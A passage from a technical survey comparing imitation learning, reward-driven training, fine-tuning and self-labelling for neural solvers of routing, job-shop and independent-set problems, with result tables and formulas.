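| 50 | Beam search | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| 100 | Greedy | 10.62 | 4.91 |
| 100 | Sampling | 1.26 | 2.69 |
| 100 | Beam search | 0.39 | 2.86 |

Imitation and reward-driven training performed almost equally at 20 cities. On larger maps, reward-driven training did better with greedy decoding, and imitation did better with search. Their different objectives may explain this. An optimal tour can be driven in either direction, but the label shows only one, so an imitator has to divide its probability between two first moves. Cross-entropy, the imitation loss, encourages this hedging wherever the label is uncertain. Reward-driven training minimises expected tour length, which is lowest when the network puts all its probability on one short tour. Hedging hurts greedy decoding, which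 gets a single attempt, but it gives a search more alternatives to explore.

Joshi and colleagues were more interested in how the networks handled maps of other sizes.

| Trained on | Tested on | Imitation, greedy | Reward, greedy | Imitation, beam search | Reward, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cities | 50 cities | 9.3 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 20 cities | 100 cities | 32.3 | 15.2 | 27.9 | 18.0 |
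| 50 cities | 20 cities | 9.1 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 50 cities | 100 cities | 9.7 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 cities | 20 cities | 48.7 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| 100 cities | 50 cities | 16.7 | 4.9 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

With greedy decoding, the reward-trained network transferred better in all six cases. With beam search, the imitation-trained network did better in four, and the reward-trained network did better only where the map size changed fivefold. On maps of 150 to 500 cities, the reward-trained network did better with every decoding method, although no network's tours were close to optimal. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers replaced the encoder (the part of the network that reads the map) or the baseline. They concluded that networks trained to imitate optimal tours overfit to the size of their training maps.

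Differences in training data may explain part of this. The imitator was trained on the same million maps 100 times, while the reward-trained network trained on new maps throughout, about 100 million in all. Giving the imitator as many different maps would have meant labelling all 100 million, which would take about eight months of processor time at the 0.22 seconds that Bello and colleagues measured for Concorde on a 100-city map.

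### Two results that favour imitation

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) got the opposite result in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder* with LEHD, a constructive solver that re-examines all the remaining cities at every step. They trained it by imitation and by reward on 50-city maps with the same computing budget, using labels from Concorde for the imitation training.

| Cities in the test maps | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
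|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.375 | 0.789 | 1.545 | 3.500 | 6.566 |
| Reward | 5.372 | 7.891 | 12.581 | 25.377 | 46.441 |

Imitation did better at every size, including sizes far from those in training, but the reward-trained network was still improving when the budget ran out. Another experiment in the paper suggests that it could have improved much further. After about nine hours of reward-driven training on 20-city maps, LEHD had a gap of 0.274% at that size and 5.463% at 100 cities. It therefore did better on 100-city maps than the version trained on 50-city maps, even though 50-city maps are much closer in size. The table shows what reward-driven learning achieves on a limited budget, but it is weak evidence of what more training could achieve.

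Luo and colleagues attribute LEHD's good transfer to its architecture. Imitation does not explain it, because when they trained an older network, POMO, on the same kind of labels, it did well at 100 cities but still poorly on large maps.

Gaile, Draguns and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Training for Neural TSP Solver*, compared imitation and reward with a third method, which learns from cost without sampling tours. If $x_{ij}$ is a heatmap solver's score for the leg from city $i$ to city $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is the leg's length, training minimises

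$$5\sum_{i \ne j} c_{ij}x_{ij} + \sum_j\Big(1-\sum_i x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \sum_i\Big(1-\sum_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \sum_{Q}\big(1-\text{cut}(Q)\big)^2.$$

The first term is the tour length with each leg weighted by its score. The next two are penalties that equal zero when exactly one leg enters each city and exactly one leaves it. The last term prevents separate loops. $Q$ is a group of cities, and $\text{cut}(Q)$ is the total score of the legs that leave it (a second check covers the legs that enter it). The sum covers only groups whose total is below 1. There are about $2^n$ groups, so a heuristic picks out the ones most likely to form a loop. Because the expression changes smoothly with the scores, the network can learn from it directly.

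The researchers tested on ordinary maps and on asymmetric ones, where every distance is random and the return trip may differ in length. The labels came from exact solvers. The table gives percentage optimality gaps with greedy decoding.

| Maps | Cities | Imitation | Smooth cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 0.22 | 1.29 | 2.75 |
| Ordinary | 50 | 4.87 | 11.42 | 7.95 |
| Asymmetric | 20 | 17.6 | 20.6 | 535 |
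| Asymmetric | 50 | 83.4 | 32.7 | 1,439 |

Imitation was best on ordinary maps, but the comparison with reward is confounded by solver type, because the reward-trained network was a constructive solver while the other two were heatmap solvers. On asymmetric maps, the reward-trained network's tours were hardly better than random ones, which had a gap of 1,492% at 50 cities. Gaile and colleagues blame the encoder, which had to compress all the distances from a city into that city's description.

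The imitation and smooth-cost networks differ only in their loss, so they allow a cleaner comparison. On asymmetric 50-city maps, the smooth-cost network had a gap of 32.7%, against 83.4% for the imitation network, which learned from optimal tours. This contradicts Gaile and colleagues' statement that imitation was superior in all their experiments. One possible reason for the imitation network's larger gap is that it learned only which leg was right, so when it could not predict that leg, it had learned nothing about which of the others were short.

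### Why the comparisons disagree

A solver trained by reward receives one number for each complete tour, while an imitator receives a target at every step and can train on any section of a labelled tour. How much this matters depends on the network. In Joshi and colleagues' solver, most of the computation happens once per map, when the encoder reads the cities, so sampling a tour adds fairly little. LEHD passes the remaining cities through six layers at every step, and Luo and colleagues describe the memory and computation needed for reward-driven training as impractically high. The two studies also tried to make the comparison fair in different ways. One used the same number of training maps for both methods, which favours reward-driven training. The other used the same computing time, which favours imitation, and did not count the time needed to produce the labels.

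The choice of network can matter more than the choice of objective. Three of these studies trained an imitator on a million optimal tours of 100 cities. The imitators' tours were longer than optimal by 39% for Bello and colleagues' pointer network, 10.6% for Joshi and colleagues' solver and 0.577% for LEHD, the last two with greedy decoding. Some of LEHD's advantage comes from its training method, which cuts random stretches out of the labelled tours to create more examples. The gap for reward-trained networks also fell, from 6.8% for Bello and colleagues to 4.9% for Joshi and colleagues. Comparing the best network trained with one objective to older networks trained with the other could therefore favour either objective.

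Nearly all the labels were optimal, which is the most favourable case for imitation. Weaker labels can change the outcome. In Ohigashi and Hamada's experiments, plain imitation of nearest neighbour gave a gap of 24.75% at 100 cities, about 20 percentage points worse than Joshi and colleagues' reward-trained network. Imitating farthest insertion gave a gap of 5.22%, about the same as the reward-trained network's.

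### What the imitation loss leaves out

Many recent heatmap solvers build on *DIFUSCO* (Sun and Yang, 2023), which uses a form of imitation called diffusion. A training program writes a labelled tour as a yes or no for every possible leg and flips some of the entries at random, and the network learns to restore the original. To solve a new map, the network starts from random entries and cleans them up over about 50 steps to produce a score for each leg. The decoder divides each score by the leg's length and adds legs to the tour from the highest result to the lowest, skipping any that conflict with earlier ones. The training labels came from Concorde for maps with up to 100 cities, LKH-3 for larger maps and KaMIS for independent sets.

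Song, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *CADO*, argue that this kind of training is flawed because it ignores both the decoder and cost.

The decoder uses only how the legs rank. Suppose two legs of equal length conflict, and the correct one has a score of 0.6. If the wrong leg's score rises from 0.1 to 0.4, its cross-entropy penalty grows from 0.11 to 0.51, but the decoder still picks the correct leg. If the wrong leg's score rises from 0.59 to 0.61, the penalty grows only from 0.89 to 0.94, but the decoder now picks the wrong leg.

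The second fault appeared in the four-house example, where the imitation loss penalises an equally short tour as much as one that is 4 km longer.

Song and colleagues compared the trained DIFUSCO network's loss with the tours decoded from its output on 100-city maps. When the loss was lower, the decoded tour usually shared more legs with the optimal tour, but the number of shared legs had almost no relation to the tour's length. The loss accounted for about 4% of the variation in the optimality gap ($R^2 = 0.038$).

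The network was already good, with an average gap of about 1%, so the result means only that reducing the imitation loss further is a poor way to shorten the tours of a well-trained imitator. A training experiment supports this, as the gap at 100 cities was 1.01% before 50% more imitation and 1.05% after. The loss is still useful, because an untrained network with a much higher loss would certainly produce longer tours.

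### Adding reward after imitation

Song and colleagues' remedy is to continue training the imitator on measured cost. They treat each cleaning step as a decision. The student starts from random entries $x_T$, produces cleaner versions $x_{T-1}, \ldots, x_0$, and passes the last one to the decoder, which builds a tour $\pi$. REINFORCE then gives the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(\theta \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(c(\pi) - b(s)\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, s)\Big].$$

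The decoder affects the gradient only through the tour length, so it can be any program. This lets the student adapt to its decoder. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the network for the usual decoder and another for a simpler nearest-neighbour decoder, then ran each copy with both decoders. The table gives the optimality gaps in per cent.

| Network | Usual decoder | Nearest-neighbour decoder |
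|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1.62 | 2.32 |
| Fine-tuned for the usual decoder | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Fine-tuned for the nearest-neighbour decoder | 0.31 | 0.31 |

With each decoder, the copy fine-tuned for it had the lowest gap, but fine-tuning in general reduced the gap much more than matching the copy to the decoder did.

In this stage, the length of each label serves as the baseline $b(s)$, and the student no longer copies the label itself. Suppose the labels for two maps have lengths 7.40 and 8.10, and the student's tours have lengths 7.50 and 8.15. If the baseline were the average over both maps, the second tour would look bad, although it is closer to its label. With the labels as baselines, the tours exceed them by 0.10 and 0.05, so the second counts as better.

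A poor label does not mislead the student, because the baseline has no effect on the average gradient. Whatever the value of $b(s)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\pi \mid s)\big] = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_\pi p_\theta(\pi \mid s) = 0,$$

since the probabilities always add up to 1. In practice, the labels' costs made only a modest difference. At 500 cities, fine-tuning with the labels' costs gave a gap of 3.0%, and fine-tuning without any labels gave 3.3%.

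Retraining every parameter at once was unstable, so the researchers retrained only the last layers in full and made small, restricted adjustments to the rest. For 500-city problems, this stage took 41 hours, while the imitation training before it took 414 hours.

### Results with and without search

The main comparison used no search, so it shows what each kind of training contributed. It included one copy of the network trained on reward from scratch and another given 50% more imitation training. The table gives the gaps in per cent. For independent sets, the gaps are measured against KaMIS, which was also the teacher.

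| Training | TSP, 500 cities | TSP, 1,000 cities | MIS, graphs from logic problems | MIS, random graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from scratch | 18.0 | 17.5 | 0.88 | 26.4 |
| Imitation | 11.2 | 11.2 | 0.33 | 18.5 |
| Imitation, 50% longer | 10.1 | 12.3 | 0.29 | 12.4 |
| Imitation, then reward | 3.0 | 6.1 | 0.16 | 4.3 |

Combining imitation with reward-driven training worked far better than either method alone. Starting from imitation makes exploration easier, because the model already samples good tours often and only has to learn which of its remaining mistakes add a lot of length. During fine-tuning on the graphs from logic problems, the gap fell by more than half while the imitation loss rose steadily, because the model found larger sets by moving away from its labels.

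Song and colleagues give the imitator's gap at 500 cities as 11.2% in one table and 9.41% in another, and *DIFUSCO* reported 10.85%. These differences are small compared with the drop to 3.0%. Longer imitation cut the gap on random graphs from 18.5% to 12.4%, although Song and colleagues call the gains from it negligible.

Although LKH-3 labelled its training data, the imitation-trained model did no better at 500 cities than farthest insertion, a simple heuristic with a gap of 10.57%. Fine-tuning reduced the model's gap to well below that.

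Fine-tuning also helped on unfamiliar maps. On real maps of 50 to 200 cities from TSPLIB, networks trained on random 100-city maps had an average gap of 1.28% after imitation and 0.46% after fine-tuning. The method also works without diffusion. At 500 cities, it reduced the gap of another heatmap solver, which scores all legs in a single pass, from 8.97% to 6.87%.

Most of the fine-tuned network's advantage disappears when 2-opt improves the finished tours. At 500 cities, the gap was 1.55% for the imitator and 0.96% for the fine-tuned network. The full version of the method also disturbs its finished tour and cleans it up again three times, which is a form of search. With this search and 2-opt, it reached a gap of 0.61% in 1.7 minutes for the whole test set. *DIFUSCO* reports that LKH-3 with a reduced number of trials needed about 3 minutes to match the optimal average length, so the fine-tuned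 network does not pass the best-solver test.

Other researchers train in the same order. Yan and colleagues included a network of this kind in their study of human tours. *Rethink Efficiency Side of Neural Combinatorial Solver* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) begins with labels and then uses direct preference optimisation, which makes the better of two solutions more probable relative to the worse one. *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (2026) describes a second stage without labels that compares several solutions to the same instance. A short 2-opt pass improves each solution before the program measures it, so the network learns to produce good starting points for 2-opt. The pass must not run too long, because it might bring all the solutions to the same local optimum, leaving no differences to learn from.

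### A test with poor labels

In the experiments above, the TSP labels were optimal or nearly so at 500 cities. Song and colleagues also trained networks on poor labels, which were 100-city tours from LKH with a time limit and had an average gap of 1.36%.

| Source of the tours | Optimality gap |
|---|---|
| Teacher: LKH with a time limit | 1.36% |
| Imitation | 11.84% |
| Imitation, then reward without labels | 1.86% |
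| Imitation, then reward with the labels' costs as baseline | 1.71% |

The imitator did much worse than its teacher. With optimal labels, the same kind of network had a gap of 1.01%, so labels 1.36 points worse produced an imitator almost 11 points worse. Ohigashi and Hamada's plain imitators, by contrast, often improved on worse teachers. Their network was a constructive solver, which can choose each city based on its earlier choices. A heatmap solver scores legs without knowing which others the decoder will choose, so uncertainty about the labels may harm it more. But Song and colleagues do not report how many poor labels they used or how long the imitator trained on them, so other explanations are possible.

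Fine-tuning on cost removed about 97% of the gap between the imitator and the teacher, but the best student's tours were still 0.35 points worse than the labels. Even that result may include some search, because the table refers to the full method, which reworks finished tours, and the paper does not state whether this step was active.

The poor labels seem to have given the student a bad starting point that fine-tuning did not fully make up for. The network's capacity was probably not the obstacle, since a network of the same design that started from optimal labels reached 0.19% at this size without any search. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the final result depends on the imitator they start from.

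### Which comparisons test the ceiling

The comparisons by Joshi and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Gaile and colleagues used exact solvers as teachers. A network cannot improve on an exact solver's solutions, so these studies test only which objective trains a better network. The same is true of Bello and colleagues' 100-city experiment. It is also true in practice of Song and colleagues' 500-city experiment, because LKH-3's tours were as short on average as Concorde's.

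Three comparisons could have shown a learned solver beating the heuristic that labelled its training data, or at least the heuristic that labelled a rival solver's data. The table lists the networks' results without search at solving time, with two exceptions. Vinyals and colleagues' network, trained by imitation, used beam search, and the network trained on tours from time-limited LKH may have reworked its own tours.

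| Teacher | Measure | Teacher | Imitation | With reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3, 50 cities | Tour length | 5.79 | 6.09 | 5.95 (no labels) |
| LKH with a time limit, 100 cities | Gap | 1.36% | 11.84% | 1.71% |
| KaMIS, random graphs | Nodes in the set (more is better) | 44.87 | 36.55 | 42.96 |

Reward-driven training gave better results than imitation in all three cases, but the teacher still had the best result. The size of the largest independent set in those graphs is unknown, so it is unclear whether KaMIS left any room for improvement.

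All three teachers were fairly strong. Joshi and colleagues' network, trained on reward without a teacher, had a greedy gap of 4.91% at 100 cities, well below the 7.62% that Ohigashi and Hamada measured for farthest insertion on similar maps. Fine-tuning a student of farthest insertion on tour length should therefore take it past its teacher. Imitation alone already achieved that, so a more useful test would fine-tune a student of nearest neighbour, whose imitators hardly improved on it.

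## Searching past the labels and training on what is found

Fine-tuning uses the measured objective values of solutions to update the network. These values can also help without further training, because a solver can produce many solutions to the same instance and keep the best. A student that only matches its teacher on average can then beat the teacher's single solution.

### Keeping the best of many samples

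Take again the teacher that makes 50 independent decisions and gets each wrong 30% of the time, for an average of 15 errors. A perfect copy that samples its decisions also averages 15, but the number varies from run to run. If $F(k)$ is the probability that a run has at most $k$ errors, the best of $K$ runs has an average of

$$\sum_{k=0}^{49}\big(1-F(k)\big)^K$$

errors. That is 10.2 errors for 10 runs, 7.1 for 128 and 5.4 for 1,000, so each further gain costs many more samples than the last.

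Selection helps even when the teacher's errors are systematic. If a teacher chooses the same wrong action 60% of the time at each of 50 decisions, a greedy copy of it gets all 50 wrong. The best of 128 runs sampled from the copy has about 21 errors, compared with the teacher's average of 30, because runs are selected by their objective value. The samples have to differ, though, and a perfect copy of nearest neighbour would produce the same tour 128 times.

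A teacher that chooses at random can gain just as much from repetition: it also gets down to 7.1 errors if it runs 128 times and keeps its best solution. Even a deterministic rule can benefit if its user adds some randomness. *Self-Labeling the Job Shop Scheduling Problem* (Corsini, Porrello and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the job shop, a version of the flexible job shop in which each operation can run on only one machine. A rule that always starts the shortest available operation gave schedules 27.4% longer than the best known. When the rule instead picked at random among its top three candidates, the best of 128 schedules was only 17.2% longer. These gains are the reason for the equal-time test.

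### LEHD and random re-construction

Sampling whole solutions becomes wasteful as they get longer. Suppose a tour consists of ten independent stretches, and the student has a 20% chance of getting each one right. It will sample a fully correct tour about once in ten million attempts. If it can redo one stretch at a time and keep the improvements, it needs about five attempts per stretch, or 50 in total.

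LEHD ("light encoder and heavy decoder"), the solver that Luo and colleagues also used to compare imitation with reward, can do this because of its design. One attention layer processes the map at the start, and six more run at every step on the current city, the destination and the cities not yet visited. The network therefore always solves the same kind of problem, finding a short path between two given cities through all the others in a set. A complete tour is the special case in which the path ends where it began. Any stretch of an optimal tour is also the shortest path between its two ends through the same cities, so LEHD can train on stretches cut from labelled tours.

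At solving time, the same skill allows a search that Luo and colleagues call random re-construction:

1. Cut a random stretch out of the current solution and choose a direction.
2. Let the network rebuild the path between the same two ends.
3. Keep the new path if it is shorter, and otherwise restore the old one.

The solution can never get worse. On the four-house road, nearest neighbour's 26 km tour contains the 24 km stretch 5–0–11–3. Rebuilding it as 5–11–0–3 shortens it to 20 km and gives one of the 22 km tours.

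On TSP maps with 1,000 cities, LEHD's greedy tours were 3.17% longer than optimal, a gap that fell to 1.22% after 100 rebuilds and 0.72% after 1,000. Rebuilding also helped POMO, the older network, which had a gap of 21.9% on 500-city maps. Sampling 100 times as many tours raised that gap to 37.3%, probably because random choices over 500 steps added errors faster than picking the best tour could remove them. Rebuilding 100 times instead lowered the gap to 11.9% and took 11 minutes rather than 16 hours.

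### A student of OR-Tools

Luo and colleagues used rebuilding to argue that poor labels do not limit LEHD. They used OR-Tools, Google's open-source optimisation software, to label 100,000 CVRP instances with 100 customers each, then trained a new copy of LEHD on them for about 75 minutes. The table gives the results on 10,000 test instances, with hybrid genetic search (HGS) as the reference. HGS is a strong heuristic for vehicle routing that repeatedly combines and improves good solutions.

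| Method | Gap to HGS | Time for all instances |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Tools (the teacher) | 6.762% | 2 hours |
| LEHD, greedy | 10.428% | 0.5 minutes |
| LEHD, 20 rebuilds | 6.249% | 3 minutes |
| LEHD, 100 rebuilds | 3.915% | 17 minutes |
| LEHD, 500 rebuilds | 2.525% | 1.4 hours |

The student falls 3.7 percentage points short of its teacher on the greedy test. It overtakes the teacher after 20 rebuilds, and after 500 its gap is less than half the teacher's. The improvement comes from a search that measures every new path.

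It is unclear whether the student would pass the equal-time test. OR-Tools ran on a single ordinary processor and LEHD on a graphics card, and Luo and colleagues warn that such times are not directly comparable. They also did not apply the same rebuilding to OR-Tools' own solutions. If the search had started from 6.762% instead of 10.428%, it would probably have reached 2.5% sooner. That would strengthen the case for the network, because a student trained only on OR-Tools' solutions would be improving them. A further control could measure the network's contribution by rebuilding the stretches with a simple insertion rule instead.

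The labels still mattered after the search. LEHD's main version, which trained for longer on a million HGS solutions, was only about 0.5% behind HGS after 500 rebuilds on the same test instances. With up to 1,000 rebuilds, it also beat LKH-3 on instances with 100 to 500 customers. But it did not beat HGS, which had produced its labels, at any size.

### Turning search into training

Solutions found by search can serve as new labels. The student samples several solutions to an instance, keeps the best, trains on it by imitation, and repeats. These labels are on average better than the student's typical solution, and they improve as the student does.

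The 50-decision example shows how fast this can work. A student that makes 15 errors per run gets labels with 7.1 errors by keeping the best of 128 runs. If it learns to match those labels on average, its next labels have 1.6 errors, and the ones after that have almost none. The loop can also correct a systematic mistake. The student that chose the same wrong action 60% of the time finds labels with about 21 errors, so the right action now appears in 58% of the decisions. After one round of training on these labels, a greedy copy makes no errors.

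For a single choice, the rule is simple. If the student makes the better choice with probability $p$ and keeps the best of $K$ samples, a perfect copy of the resulting labels makes it with probability

$$p_{\text{new}} = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $K=10$, a choice that starts with a probability of 0.1% rises to 1%, then 10%, then 63%, and is nearly certain after the fourth round. A choice with probability zero stays at zero. The calculation assumes that the student learns every label perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new instances, which real networks do only approximately.

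Luo and colleagues tried one round of this with LEHD. They first trained it on measured tour length, then used rebuilding to label 200,000 maps of 100 cities and trained it on those labels. Its greedy gap at 100 cities was 1.07%, compared with 0.58% for the version trained on a million optimal tours.

### SLIM: one self-label per instance

Corsini and colleagues' method, SLIM (Self-Labeling Improvement Method), is the simplest form of the loop. For each training instance, the network samples 256 schedules. The one that finishes earliest becomes the label for one cross-entropy update, and the program discards the rest. The next time the same instance comes up, the network samples a new set. Training used 30,000 random job-shop instances with 10 to 20 jobs and 10 to 20 machines, and took about 120 hours.

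On 80 standard test instances compiled by Éric Taillard, the network's greedy schedules were 13.4% longer than the best known. Three simple dispatching rules did worse, even when the best of 128 randomised schedules was taken from each (14.5% to 17.2% longer), so the network's advantage over them does not depend on search. Taking the best of 128 schedules from the network reduced its figure to 8.4%, and taking the best of 512 reduced it to 7.8%. CP-SAT, a general-purpose solver in OR-Tools, produced schedules 2.0% longer than the best known with a limit of one hour per instance.

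The results were less favourable on the second benchmark, where the greedy network (20.3%) only just beat the best randomised rule (20.4%), and an older heuristic, shifting bottleneck, beat both (17.2%).

Corsini and colleagues also trained the same network with proximal policy optimisation, a common form of reward-driven learning. The network learned faster with SLIM and was better at the end of training. One possible reason is that the reward-driven version rewarded each scheduling decision for how little it delayed the schedule so far, which may be a poor guide to the final result, whereas SLIM compares only finished schedules. SLIM is wasteful, however, because 255 of every 256 schedules are used only to establish that they were worse.

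### Sampling without repeats

Once a model's predictions are confident, it tends to sample the same solution repeatedly. Pirnay and Grimm (2024), in *Self-Improvement for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, cite a test in which about 88% of 1,280 sampled tours were duplicates for 50-city maps and about 17% for 100-city maps. Their own training loop therefore never samples the same solution twice.

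The program stores the sampled solutions as branches of a tree. After each draw, it subtracts the solution's probability from every branch that led to it and rescales the remaining probabilities, so that no solution is drawn twice. On the four-house road, a student that gives the 26 km tour a very high probability can miss the 22 km tour in ten ordinary draws, but is certain to find it within two draws if repeats are excluded.

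Pirnay and Grimm draw 128 solutions per instance in four rounds of 32, and use what each round reveals to guide the next. If $Q_S(x,a)$ is again the student's own cost-to-go and $V(x)$ its expected final cost in state $x$, the new probabilities are

$$p'(a \mid x) \;\propto\; p(a \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\sigma\,[V(x)-Q_S(x,a)]\big).$$

Actions that lead to better solutions than expected become more likely, and $\sigma$ controls by how much. At kilometre 5, where the student's expected tour length is 25.6 km, $\sigma = 0.3$ raises the probability of driving to the house at 11 from 10% to 27%. Pirnay and Grimm prove that this change cannot make the average solution worse. In practice they use a cruder version, because few sampled solutions share a long beginning, which makes it hard to estimate how good individual actions are. The program instead credits every action in a solution with the amount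 by which that solution is better than the average.

The program adds the best solution for each instance to a training set, which grows until the student's greedy results improve. The program then empties the set, because a better student should be able to find better labels.

The routing experiments compare this loop with imitation of strong solvers. They use BQ, a nine-layer constructive solver that, like LEHD, reprocesses the remaining cities at every step. One copy trained on a million optimal tours from Concorde or, for CVRP, on HGS solutions, while the others trained on labels they generated themselves. All training instances had 100 cities or customers. The table gives percentage gaps with greedy decoding.

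| Test instances | Solver labels | Self-labels, no repeats | Self-labels, no repeats, guided rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSP, 100 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| TSP, 1,000 | 1.72 | 2.34 | 2.11 |
| CVRP, 100 | 3.03 | 3.93 | 3.26 |
| CVRP, 1,000 | 5.30 | 8.47 | 8.33 |

On 100-city maps, the model trained without a solver's tours did practically as well as the one trained on optimal tours, but it fell behind on larger instances, especially for CVRP. Pirnay and Grimm suggest that the order of the routes in the labels explains the gap. BQ learns best from solutions that begin with the routes that fill the vehicle most, and self-labels cannot guarantee nearly full routes.

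The job shop gave the most impressive results. The table shows average gaps on Taillard's 80 instances.

| Method | One greedy schedule | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest operation first | 27.4% | 17.2% |
| Most operations remaining first | 20.1% | 14.5% |
| SLIM | 13.4% | 8.4% |
| Pirnay and Grimm | 8.1% | 4.8% |

Better sampling explains only part of the lead over SLIM, because Pirnay and Grimm also used a different network. Without the guidance between rounds, their greedy gap was 9.0%, still far below SLIM's. On the ten largest instances, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, the greedy student had a gap of 1.7% without any search at solving time, while CP-SAT, a strong general-purpose solver, was at 3.9% after an hour on each. However, Corsini and colleagues note that specialised job-shop heuristics generally still outperform constructive networks.

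### Self-labels for very large routing problems

Sampling 128 complete solutions is impractical with 100,000 cities. *Self-Improved Learning for Scalable Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2024) replaced this sampling with LEHD's rebuilding step. The method, SIL, starts with a network trained on the measured cost of 20-city tours. The network improves a stored solution for every training instance by rebuilding many separate stretches at once, each at most 1,000 cities long. After 100 rounds of rebuilding, it trains on stretches of the improved solutions for 20 passes, then repeats the cycle.

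Unlike SLIM, SIL keeps its progress on an instance, because each cycle starts from the best solution so far. It also needs few instances. A tour of 100,000 cities contains so many stretches that 100 such tours were enough. To reduce computation, the network uses a simplified form of attention. It passes information through a few representative cities instead of comparing every city with every other, so the work per step grows in proportion to the number of cities rather than its square.

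*Boosting Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Large-Scale Vehicle Routing Problems* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to SIL, tests more directly whether a learned solver can surpass a weak heuristic that labelled its training data. It replaces SIL's reward-driven start with initial labels from random insertion, which adds the cities in random order, placing each where it lengthens the tour least. The table gives percentage gaps relative to LKH-3 for the TSP and HGS for CVRP.

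| Test instances | Random insertion | Student, greedy | Student, 1,000 rounds of rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSP, 1,000 | 12.9 | 1.95 | 0.38 |
| TSP, 10,000 | 13.9 | 4.05 | 1.81 |
| TSP, 100,000 | 14.2 | 6.13 | 2.45 |
| CVRP, 1,000 | 58.2 | 5.01 | 2.72 |
| CVRP, 10,000 | 78.6 | 1.50 | −0.66 |
| CVRP, 100,000 | 98.3 | −0.22 | −2.55 |

The student passes the greedy test against random insertion by a wide margin at every size. The later labels were solutions that the student had improved using measured objective values, so imitation alone did not produce this result. But no stronger solver supplied any labels, so the quality of the first labels did not limit how well the student could perform.

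The negative gaps on CVRP mean that the student also beat HGS, although HGS was not its teacher. With 100,000 customers, 1,000 rounds of rebuilding took 2.2 hours on a graphics card, against 24 hours for HGS. However, HGS is a weak reference at this size. When SIL was tested on four standard benchmark instances with 15,000 to 30,000 customers, HGS was still 7.0% behind the best known solutions after five hours. SIL was 9.4% behind on the same instances. A student that beats HGS on random instances may therefore not be close to the best known methods, and it may lose its lead on more realistic instances. On the TSP, LKH-3 stayed ahead of both versions at every size.

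Training on large instances seems to have mattered more than having excellent labels. Luo and colleagues trained a copy of the successor network on solver-made labels for CVRP instances with 100 customers. On instances with 1,000 customers, this copy had a greedy gap of 12.7%, compared with 5.0% for the version trained on labels it made itself at that size.

*LocalEscaper* (2025) describes a related method for TSP maps with 1,000 to 10,000 cities that also starts from poor labels. Rebuilding one stretch of a tour at a time can only rearrange cities that are already close together in the visiting order. Two parts of a tour may run side by side on the map but be thousands of stops apart in that order, so no short stretch contains both. *LocalEscaper* therefore adds a second network for regional reconstruction. The program picks a random point on the map, removes 60 legs of the tour near it,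 and has the network reconnect the pieces. In one of the tested modes, a constructive network first builds a tour greedily, and the two rebuilding networks then improve it over 100 rounds.

### TRM4CO: improving on KaMIS

In the job-shop and routing experiments, the loop replaced a teacher or started from a very weak one. *Compute Time Scaling with Recursive Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, by Zhang and Swoboda, from September 2026, tests it on a student that has already learned from a strong heuristic. Their solver, TRM4CO, is a small network of about 7 million parameters that runs many times on the same instance. It keeps two sets of numbers for each node, an answer $y$ and a working memory $z$. With $e$ for the encoded instance and $f_\theta$ for the network, one cycle is

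$$z \leftarrow f_\theta(z+y+e)\ \text{ six times, then }\ y \leftarrow f_\theta(z+y)\ \text{ once.}$$

A step consists of three such cycles, after which a decoder can turn $y$ into a solution. The network has only two standard transformer layers, but 32 steps apply each of them 672 times. Users can increase the number of steps, or start several rollouts (parallel runs that differ because the program adds random noise to $z$) and keep the best result.

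For independent sets, the decoder works by peeling. It adds the two highest-scoring nodes to the set, removes them and their neighbours from the graph, and runs the network again on what is left. This is slow, but it reduced one imitation-trained network's gap to its KaMIS labels to 2.7%, from 9.1% when the network chose the whole set at once.

The teacher, KaMIS with ten seconds per graph, labelled 16,384 random graphs of 700 to 800 nodes. The student first trained on these labels. Then, every 200 passes through the training data, it solved every training graph with four rollouts and replaced a label whenever it found a larger independent set. After 3,000 passes with relabelling, about 16% of the labels were larger than KaMIS's, by one node on average.

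The table gives results on 128 test graphs. The gaps are relative to a longer KaMIS run, the usual reference for this benchmark. KaMIS ran on an ordinary processor and the other methods on a graphics card.

| Method | Average set size | Gap | Seconds per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaMIS, short run (the teacher) | 44.63 | 0.53% | 10 |
| KaMIS, longer run (the reference) | 44.87 | 0% | 24 |
| TRM4CO, KaMIS labels, 10 rollouts | 43.73 | 2.53% | about 19 |
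| TRM4CO, self-labels only, 10 rollouts | 44.23 | 1.43% | about 19 |
| TRM4CO, KaMIS labels then self-labels, 10 rollouts | 44.37 | 1.11% | 19 |
| The same network, 200 rollouts | 45.04 | −0.38% | 373 |
| RLSA, a sampler without learning | 45.05 | −0.40% | 0.65 |

Self-relabelling cut the student's gap by more than half, but better labels may not be the only reason. If 16% of the labels gained one node, the average label grew by only 0.16 nodes, whereas the student's test solutions grew by 0.64. The student also trained for 3,000 extra passes, and no control trained for as long on the unchanged labels. Extra training can matter a great deal on this kind of graph, as it did in Song and colleagues' experiments.

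The student trained without KaMIS labels had a gap of 1.43%, smaller than the 2.53% of the student that only imitated KaMIS. Its first labels for the graphs were its own guesses before any training. By the end, its labels matched or beat those of KaMIS on 42% of the training graphs. This student, too, had more training than the imitator, with 14,000 passes against 10,000.

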